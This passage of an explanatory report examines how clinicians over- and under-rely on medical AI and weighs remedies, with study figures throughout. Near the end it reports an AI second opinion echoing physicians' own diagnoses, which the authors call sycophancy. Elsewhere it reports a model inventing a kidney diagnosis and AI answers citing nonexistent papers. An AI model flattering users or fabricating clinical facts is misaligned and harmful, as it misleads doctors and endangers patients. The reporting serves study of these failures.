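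A radiologist who also gives the tool too little weight might arrive at 67% by luck, because the two errors partly cancel when she and the tool agree. When they disagree, underweighting the tool leaves her too close to her first view.

People can rely too much and too little in the same session. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA and could revise their own. CORA combines a language model with a search of medical sources and cites what it finds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

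On Schemmer's two measures, participants switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. They chose wrongly about a third of the time in each situation.

### Where the errors come from

People rely too much on AI partly because skipping checks saves effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide limited attention. People skip independent checks more often when they have a lot else to think about. Skipping a check can be reasonable, since the check may be more trouble than the error it would catch. But a doctor who skips checks on meeting summaries makes a mistake by doing the same with drug doses.

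A doctor may also become more confident in her reading without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed the rating itself because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement.

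Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one considers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A person's own answer can also be an anchor, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected in their hotel-review experiment. Anchoring can therefore make people rely too much on an AI if its answer came first, or too little if their own did.

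Feedback ought to correct both over-reliance and under-reliance, but doctors get little of it, and what they get can mislead them. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year using the hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a screening programme where 1% of patients have a tumour. She will see 495 false flags a year, or nearly ten a week, and will soon find them irritating. The tool will also miss five tumours a year, but she will learn almost nothing about these misses because each may take a year or more to be discovered, possibly at another hospital. If an update cut the tool's sensitivity to 70%, it would miss 15 tumours a year, and she might well not notice.

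Experiments by Vinas and colleagues show that even immediate feedback may not help if the AI has influenced the treatment. In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who compared those totals would think the AI had been right, although the difference came entirely from the unequal treatment. To detect the error, she had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

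In the second experiment, the physicians left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, on average, so they had very few cases from which to learn that patients recovered just as often without the drug.

People also judge an adviser by signals that have little to do with its record. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. In two of them, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when told it came from a human. In another, clinicians agreed more with advice phrased as an instruction than with advice that presented information neutrally. Language models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, so they may make automation bias worse. The studies found by *Augmentation or erosion?* had not tested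 this directly.

Early experience probably also matters. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct AI suggestions before the first wrong one. By the rule for clean records, ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and the AI's error rate over all 50 mammograms was 24%.

### When the skill itself fades

A doctor who has used an AI for a long time may no longer be able to catch its mistakes. The main evidence for this kind of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before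 and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomise patients, so those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas. Critics also pointed to the workload, because tired doctors find fewer adenomas. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 734 of them with AI.

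Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight polyps, and searched less carefully without it. A reminder might fix that habit, whereas lost skill would need retraining. We can't tell the two apart from a single observational study, but it is enough reason for a hospital to measure from time to time how its doctors perform without the AI.

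Lost skill also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose the expected loss from leaving a drug dose unchecked is £100, and a doctor can check the dose from her own knowledge in a few minutes of her time, worth £30. If she would spot 75% of wrong doses, the check saves £75 on average, so it is worth making. If her knowledge fades until she spots only 25%, the check saves £25, and she does better to skip it. She then gets less practice and spots even fewer. Looking the dose up in a reliable reference would break this cycle, because that check depends much less on her memory. A radiologist has no such reference for a scan, so her own skill matters more.

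### Remedies tested outside medicine

The most direct remedy is to show users the AI's stated confidence, but this works only if that confidence matches the AI's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues found a large benefit from calibrated confidence in an experiment where 184 people solved logic puzzles. Participants tended to accept the AI's answers when it stated high confidence, even if the answers were wrong, and they rejected correct answers when its stated confidence was too low for its accuracy. They also found the AI more useful when its stated confidence was high, which gives vendors an incentive to make their products sound confident.

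Warning people that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated doesn't seem to undo the harm. Li and colleagues asked participants to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 70% for one group, 80% for a second and 60% for a third. Its advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when it was calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

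In a second experiment, the researchers told new participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters recognised the miscalibration, compared with just over a quarter before. But they also trusted the AI's answers less, rejected more of the correct ones and did not improve significantly overall. Developers would do better to recalibrate the AI's confidence before showing it to users.

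Another option is to state how accurate the AI has been. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants. The paper draws lessons for physicians but doesn't identify the participants as clinicians. Stating the AI's accuracy on past cases similar to the current one improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

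This makes sense because a radiologist can use a low accuracy figure for scans taken after lung surgery to decide when to overrule a tool, which she can't do with an overall average. The participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the system any better, so a hospital that relied on a questionnaire would have missed the benefit.

It is hard to decide which past cases count as similar. Matching only on age and sex would miss the lung surgery, and matching on every detail would leave too few cases for a reliable figure. With 24 right answers in 40 similar cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

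Researchers have also tried to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 lay participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the recommendation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A clinic that introduced such a design would probably face complaints, and its staff might try to avoid using it as intended.

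### Remedies tested on clinicians

The clinical evidence deserves more weight here, though it also comes mostly from artificial settings. Only two of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical environments.

Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy. Of the 13 studies in the review that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Explanations sometimes helped clinicians accept correct advice or reduced their trust in wrong advice, but in three studies they made clinicians more likely to go wrong when the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

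The format of the explanations may account for part of this disagreement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and images. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with the bare diagnosis.

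Some of the 7.2-point difference may not be due to the explanation, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. They were correct for 80% of patients with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it, so the step-by-step group had slightly better advice to follow. The difference between the groups was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

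The list of five diagnoses had little effect on accuracy, although it resembles how doctors normally reason. The trade summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* adds that the list increased the risk of following wrong suggestions.

Source citations seem to be a better kind of explanation because a doctor can check them. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated its citations found support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. It is therefore sensible for a doctor to give more weight to an answer with a supporting source.

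When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they saw support and 34% if they didn't. Over the whole study, physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

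These comparisons aren't randomised, because the physicians decided for themselves what counted as support. Someone who already finds an answer plausible may read its source more generously. A citation also shows only that some text is consistent with the answer, and that text may concern a different kind of patient. Checking a citation properly means asking whether the source applies to the patient being treated, which takes longer than finding a matching sentence.

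*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising result. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious errors. As a nudge, half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models. The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

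The trial can't separate the effects of the two parts. If overall accuracy is as unhelpful as Gurney and Wang's team found, the traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, since only it differed between cases. The errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones, because the researchers planted them and three models that had no part in making a planted error may spot it readily. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share a naturally occurring mistake and give it a green light. A physician who had learned to check less carefully at green would then be worse off. Before a hospital adopts the nudge, it should test the colours on real errors and measure how often green is wrong.

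Asking clinicians for their own answer first is cheaper and needs no second AI. The Columbia research on anchoring supports it, and in the interview study *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians said they preferred to complete their own assessment and then use the system's recommendation to question it. The benefit isn't certain, since AI helped the physicians in Everett's trial whether they saw it before or after forming an opinion. An early answer at least leaves a record of what the doctor thought, which a hospital needs to find out whether she gave up right answers or kept wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation.

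General education about AI has the weakest support. Jackson and colleagues found that this education did not change clinicians' trust. They also found that clinicians who knew more about AI made no better decisions with it, and in one study made worse ones. Training on a particular tool could be more useful. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians' responses to advice, suggests letting them practise on selected cases that show the tool's strengths and weaknesses, though it leaves open how this would be done.

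A hospital could build such a library from its silent trial. Ten successes in a row can make a tool look more reliable than it is, and Dietvorst's experiments suggest that a run of failures would make people avoid a good one. The library should therefore include errors at about their true rate and separately mark the kinds of patient on whom they cluster, so that a radiologist learns to be wary of the tool for patients who have had lung surgery but not for ordinary chests.

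## Pattern recognition and judgement in clinical tasks

A radiologist who practises with a tumour detector learns how far to rely on it for that one task. Doctors also use AI for many tasks that nobody has studied so closely, and a popular rule is to rely on it more for recognising patterns than for exercising judgement. Under this rule, a doctor can let AI help her read an X-ray or diagnose a disease, but she should choose the treatment herself.

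The rule roughly follows medical researchers' distinction between diagnostic reasoning, which works out what is wrong with a patient, and management reasoning, which decides what to do about it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) describes diagnosis as a classification task that often has a single right answer. Management may have no right answer, because every option, including waiting, carries some risk.

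The distinction is a real one, but it turns out to be a poor guide to how well AI performs.

### Four features behind the labels

"Pattern" and "judgement" each bundle together several properties of a task. A doctor can ask about them separately:

1. Is there an agreed right answer? If experts can't say which outputs were right, nobody can calculate an error rate, and confidence in the AI has nothing to match.
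2. Does feedback come quickly? Fast feedback lets a hospital notice that a tool has got worse, and lets a doctor learn where it fails.
3. Does the input hold all the relevant information? An AI that sees only a scan can't allow for an operation that the scan doesn't show.
4. Does the choice depend on the patient's values? If it does, two patients with identical test results may need different advice.

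Reading images often does well on all four features, which is probably why the rule sounds right, but the features don't always occur together. Software that predicts from a scan whether someone will have a stroke in the next ten years recognises a pattern, but its users will wait ten years for feedback. Choosing an antibiotic is a treatment decision, but once a laboratory has shown which drugs kill the patient's bacteria, the choice has something close to a right answer, and the doctor will usually know within days whether the drug is working.

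### A lung nodule and an early prostate cancer

A lung nodule is a small spot on a scan that may be cancer or a harmless scar. Early prostate cancer often grows so slowly that a man can choose between treatment, such as surgery, and surveillance. Under surveillance, his doctors monitor the cancer with regular tests and treat it if it progresses.

| Feature | Is this lung nodule cancer? | Surgery or surveillance for this man? |
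|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer | Yes, from a biopsy or from whether the nodule grows | No, though trials can show how each group fares on average |
| Quick feedback | Days after a biopsy, but months or years without one | Often ten years or more, and never for the option he didn't choose |
| Information in the input | Mostly in the scan, though earlier scans and smoking history help | Test results are in his record, but his priorities may not be |
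| Patient's values | Hardly matter | Matter a great deal |

The cases so far support the popular rule, but the radiologist's work doesn't end when she has estimated the chance of cancer. Goh and colleagues describe a 2 cm nodule that doctors find by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. Such a nodule is quite likely to be cancer. Whether it is cancer has a right answer, but what to do next doesn't. An immediate biopsy might suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while one who will come back could have it later as an outpatient. A patient who dislikes invasive procedures might have another kind of scan first, and for someone with a short life expectancy it may be enough to repeat the scan from time to time.

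AI could also do part of the prostate decision well. Suppose, using invented figures, that surgery lowers the chance of the cancer spreading from 9% to 5% but causes lasting incontinence in 20% of men. If the harm of the cancer spreading counts as 1, a man who thinks incontinence would be a tenth as bad has an expected harm of 0.09 under surveillance and 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07 with surgery, so he should choose surgery. The expected harm of surgery rises to 0.15 for a man who thinks incontinence would be half as bad as the cancer spreading, so he should choose surveillance.

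The two men agree on the probabilities but disagree about what to do. An AI could estimate those probabilities perfectly and still be unable to determine which option to recommend. In terms of the decision threshold, it can supply p, but the costs have to come from the patient. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin et al., 2026) also includes patients' preferences, along with the constraints of the health system, among the things a care plan has to take into account.

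### How much radiologists gain from AI

The largest study of individual differences among radiologists found that they did not benefit reliably from AI that reads images, though they should have if the popular rule were a good one. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without an AI's predictions. The team included all four researchers behind the earlier experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

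For each of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist stated a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured error as the distance between this number and the true value, which was also a probability. Averaged over all the findings, the effect of AI ranged from increasing one radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing another's by 1.4. On whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of that spread was due to chance, and after the researchers corrected for it, the half of the radiologists who did best with AI improved by about 0.5 points on average, while the other half got worse by about 0.4.

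Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI didn't reliably gain more from it either.

A radiologist who does badly on a few X-rays partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time, even if the AI doesn't help. When Yu and colleagues measured unassisted skill and improvement with AI on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. The pattern disappeared when they used separate sets for the two measurements. A hospital that plans to give a tool only to its weakest readers should also use separate sets when testing them.

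The size of the AI's error did make a difference. When its prediction was within 20 points of the truth, the radiologists' own error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. Such large mistakes were very rare, but the radiologists couldn't reliably recognize them even with the X-ray in front of them. The AI gave them only a probability for each finding and didn't show which part of the image had produced it.

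Results from other imaging studies are also mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of research on a three-dimensional type of mammogram, found no significant improvement when radiologists had AI assistance. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), radiologists' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases with AI and 75.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced readers gained the most in that study. Yu and colleagues did not find this pattern in their study, which was much larger and examined the question more carefully.

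The type of image matters too. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) pooled earlier studies and found that AI-assisted readers did worse on flat X-rays than on CT or MRI scans. This fits the third feature, since a flat X-ray contains less information about a bone than a three-dimensional scan. "Reading images" is therefore too broad a category for a single level of reliance.

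All of the above concerns AI that helps people read images. General-purpose language models, many of which now accept images as well as text, may be weaker at reading images than at the tasks people call judgement. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) note that existing studies suggest such models are more limited when they reason about images and other non-text inputs.

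*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises a more favourable result from a 2026 trial by Saab and colleagues. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 19 primary care physicians each held text consultations with actors playing patients. The model's top three diagnoses included the right one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the physicians. But the images used in the consultations were photographs of skin, electrocardiograms and clinical documents, so the trial provides little evidence about difficult scans. A radiologist shouldn't assume that a chatbot can read a CT scan just because it gives good advice about one described to it in words.

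### Language models on diagnosis and treatment

Two randomised trials, both using GPT-4 and written cases, allow a rough comparison of diagnosis with management. In the diagnosis trial, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 hardly raised physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher. All 22 surviving transcripts show that the physicians used the tool. The trial can rule out a large benefit from access, but not a modest one.

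In the management trial, 92 physicians received five cases, with the information revealed in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which Goh and colleagues suggest may have given them time to consider the patient's circumstances.

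GPT-4 therefore helped physicians more clearly with management, the opposite of what the popular rule predicts. However, this contrast is only weak evidence against the rule. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, points out that it could come from differences in the tasks, the information, the scoring or how the physicians used the model.

Brodeur and colleagues then tested newer models from OpenAI's o1 series. One experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. At three stages of each patient's visit, the o1 model and two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

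| Stage of the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two physicians. By admission, when everyone had more information, its lead was two patients. Both physicians were internal medicine specialists working from the written record, so the experiment doesn't show how o1 compares with an emergency doctor at the bedside. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, which the experiment didn't test.

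For management, o1-preview answered the same five cases that Goh and colleagues had used in their trial. Its median score was 89%, compared with trial scores of 34% for physicians using conventional resources, 41% for physicians with GPT-4, and 42% for GPT-4 alone.

Some of that lead may come from the marking. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), lists different graders from those who marked the physicians' answers in the original trial. However, more generous marking could hardly explain the whole gap.

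Other studies also find that AI chooses treatments well. Liévin and colleagues had actors play patients over several visits, and the AI's management plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for primary care physicians. In *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making* (2025), an AI system did about as well as trainee eye doctors at diagnosis and better at planning treatment. In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm* (2026), an older model, Gemini Pro 1.5, got 59% of treatment questions right and 36% of diagnosis questions, although the test had 120 questions in total.

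These models are older than the ones doctors can use today. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and o1-preview from September 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that newer models had replaced o1 by the time they published. Current models would probably score at least as well on the same tests. AI doesn't seem to be weak at judgement as these tests measure it.

### What rubrics and written cases leave out

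A rubric lists the points an answer can earn. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of the management trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain that experts agreed on the rubrics and tried to make them thorough. The scores have no pass mark, so a physician who scores 40% hasn't necessarily treated the patient badly, and may only have listed fewer reasonable considerations than the experts did.

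The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* includes one case with its rubric. A 72-year-old woman has several short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke, in the days after an abdominal operation. One question is whether to start her on a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely, and what would influence the decision. It is worth nine points, including two for saying yes and two for mentioning the patient's preference or tolerance of risk.

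An answer therefore gets as much credit for the words "patient preference" as for the decision itself. Nobody has to ask the woman what she prefers, and nobody can, because she is hypothetical. A doctor talking to a real patient might learn that she has seen a relative die of a stroke, or that she lives alone and often falls. The rubric can test whether someone remembers that values matter, but not whether they find out what this patient's values are and change the plan accordingly.

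The rubric also favors one decision where doctors may reasonably differ. One physician in the supplement decided against the drug for the time being because of the recent surgery and how long the episodes had lasted, and suggested heart monitoring and an early cardiology appointment. The rubric has no points for that decision, and the physician's brief answers earned 8 of the 23 points for the case. Another physician, who wrote at length, earned 21 points (91%), about the same as a typical answer from o1-preview.

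Longer answers tend to score higher. Goh and colleagues found that scores rose by about 0.3 points for each extra 100 characters, and adjusting for length cut GPT-4's benefit to physicians from 6.5 percentage points to 3.7. But length can't account for most of o1-preview's lead. After statistical adjustment, the model led physicians without AI by 48 points. At 0.3 points per 100 characters, it would have had to write about 16,000 more characters per case for length to explain that whole lead.

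The management trial did not penalise wrong statements either. GPT-4's printed answer to the case refers to the woman's stage II chronic kidney disease, which the printed case never mentions. The answer then suggests apixaban or dabigatran, either of which earns full marks for the choice of drug. A doctor who copied the invented diagnosis into the woman's record could affect her treatment for years. Goh and colleagues did separately rate the potential harm of the physicians' answers, and found little difference between physicians who had GPT-4 and those who did not.

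Tests for harm give less reassuring results than the rubrics do. A model can be much better at naming the most likely disease without avoiding many more of the worst mistakes. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Some models made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in as many as 22.2% of cases. A model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on other tests. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview usually listed most of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, but not significantly more than the physicians did.

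A written case also gives the reader information that a doctor would normally have to collect. Somebody has already interviewed the patient, examined them and left out most of what didn't matter. In a 2026 simulation by Ferber and colleagues, AI agents had to request information from emergency patients' records themselves. Their diagnoses were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for physicians, but they requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures. The physicians requested even fewer, 38.3%. This suggests that scores on complete written cases are weak evidence of how well anyone will do when they have to find the important fact themselves.

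Asking physicians whether an AI's answer was good may not fill these gaps. In a study in the March 2026 issue of *PLOS Digital Health*, expert physicians assessed answers to difficult clinical questions from real practice. Their satisfaction with the AI's answers did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness, according to MedINT's *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), a press release about the study. Some of the answers cited papers that didn't exist or had nothing to do with the question.

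MedINT's clinical team carried out the study with researchers at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel. The company sells a system that helps clinicians verify an AI's sources, so it has a commercial interest in showing that physicians can't judge its answers unaided. The press release also gives no figures. The finding is still plausible because the earlier experiments with trust questionnaires showed that people's impressions of an AI can fail to reflect how much they gain from it.

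### Why checking matters more than the label

The four features matter largely because they determine whether anyone can check the AI. A hospital can check a tool in advance by comparing its outputs with known answers, or a doctor can check a single output before acting on it. Each kind of check is possible for some pattern tasks and some treatment decisions, and difficult for others.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
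|---|---|---|
| Recognising a pattern | Software outlines a suspected fracture, and the radiologist looks at that part of the bone. | Software predicts from a normal-looking scan that the patient will develop cancer within ten years. |
| Choosing an action | A language model advises against a drug because it interacts with another, and the doctor looks up the interaction. | A language model recommends surveillance to a man it knows only from his medical record. |

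Suppose the drug advice and the cancer prediction are each wrong 5% of the time, and a mistake does £2,000 worth of harm on average. Acting on either one unchecked has an expected loss of £100. Looking up the interaction takes £5 worth of the doctor's time and catches nearly every error, so she can use the drug advice at a total cost of little more than £5. She has no such check for the prediction, so its expected loss stays at £100. She therefore has good reason to rely more on the checked drug advice, although choosing a drug is supposed to be a matter of judgement.

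The experiments on clinicians fit this account. The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues were doing a classic pattern-recognition task, but they saw only probabilities, which gave them little to check, and the AI's large errors misled them. The dermatology physicians who used CORA were answering clinical questions and could read its sources. CORA's answers were more often right when the physicians judged that the sources supported them. Neither study varied how easy checking was while keeping the task the same, so the account is an inference rather than a tested result.

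A doctor also gains little from being able to check an output if she doesn't check it. She may still be justified in relying on an output she can't check if the tool has a good record on similar patients. For a ten-year prediction, building a full record requires waiting ten years or running the tool on scans from ten years ago, when the scanners and treatments were different.

A doctor can often make treatment advice easier to check by splitting it into parts. If a language model recommends surveillance for early prostate cancer, she can compare its estimate of the chance of spread with outcomes in similar men, and its figures for side effects with published trials. She can consult a guideline to see whether the model left out an option. But she has to ask the patient how much he would mind incontinence compared with living with an untreated cancer.

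## Second opinion or authority

Splitting treatment advice into parts makes it easier to check, but someone still has to check it. A hospital decides whether anyone will be there to do so when it chooses the AI's role, which can range from an optional reference for doctors to a system that decides without them.

### Six roles

| Role | What happens | Who can catch whose errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference on request | The doctor asks the AI when she has a question. | She can check its answer. It can catch only the errors she thinks to ask about. |
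| Opinion after the doctor's own | She records her view and then sees the AI's. | Each can catch the other's errors. |
| Opinion before the doctor's own | She sees the AI's answer and then decides. | She can catch its errors if its answer doesn't sway her. It can point out what she would have missed, but nothing checks her final decision. |
| Triage | The AI determines how many people look at a case, or how soon. | Readers can catch its errors, but a case that it wrongly ranks as low-risk gets less of their attention. |
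| Replacement of one of two readers | The AI and one person read every case, and people settle the disagreements. | The AI and the remaining reader can catch each other's errors. Whatever only the second person would have caught is lost. |
| Decision without review | The AI's output settles the matter. | Nobody, until the patient comes back or someone audits the records. |

The AI's authority increases only roughly from the top of the table to the bottom, because a single use such as triage can give it more or less authority. People are still largely in charge when triage sends a low-risk scan to one radiologist instead of two, but if it sends the scan to nobody, the AI's decision goes unreviewed.

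Some AI systems already work without review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of an autonomous system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in 900 people with diabetes. No specialist reviewed the images at the point of care. The system's specificity was 90.7% and its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it would miss the disease in about one in eight patients who have it. A clinic might reasonably accept that if its patients would otherwise have no eye examination, but it would be harder to defend where a specialist who misses fewer cases is available.

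### Why independence matters

Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of tumours and an AI misses 10%. If their errors are independent and the hospital acts on everything either finds, together they miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

Now suppose the radiologist sees the AI's answer first. She still acts on every flag, but when there is no flag she defers to the AI 80% of the time and relies on her own reading the other 20%. When the AI fails to flag a tumour, she misses it every time she defers and a fifth of the time she relies on her own reading, so she misses 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84% of these tumours. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.84 = 8.4% of all tumours, about four times as many as before, even though neither the radiologist nor the AI has become less accurate.

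She does even more harm if she treats flags the same way, following 80% of them and relying on her own reading for the rest. The pair then miss 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% of tumours, more than the 10% the AI misses alone.

Errors can also overlap when neither reader sees the other's answer. If an AI misses 100 of 1,000 tumours and a radiologist misses 200, both will miss about 20 of the same tumours if their errors are independent. But some tumours are faint enough to be difficult for anyone, and if both miss the same 60, the joint miss rate is 6% instead of 2%. Developers can probably reduce this overlap by training an AI on tumours that radiologists have missed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report that the training and test data for one mammography system included earlier images showing cancers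 that radiologists had missed.

Acting on every finding from either reader also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and their errors are independent, together they flag 19%. Screening programmes therefore often send disagreements to an arbitrator or a consensus meeting, which can discard a correct flag along with the false ones.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a study of Australia's BreastScreen programme, examined replacing one of two radiologists with AI, with arbitration. This cut the volume of reading by 41.4% and lowered the number of women recalled for further tests, but it also found slightly fewer cancers. Yet the AI had flagged some cancers that the radiologists missed and that came to light only later. Nobody had acted on those flags, so the study can't show how many an arbitrator would have accepted.

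Human readers aren't always independent of each other either. In Germany's programme, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region that Lång and colleagues studied, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion. An AI second reader there might give a more independent opinion than the radiologist it replaces.

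### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

These calculations suggest that a doctor should commit to an answer before she sees the AI's, but the most direct test of this found no clear advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a synthesis of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

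Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it. The 3-percentage-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

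One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion wasn't independent. The AI received the physician's answers with the case, and they influenced its output even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers, though this trial didn't test that.

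The physicians' first answers in the AI-second group also served as the baseline for conventional resources. Some of that group's improvement might therefore come from looking at the case again rather than from the AI.

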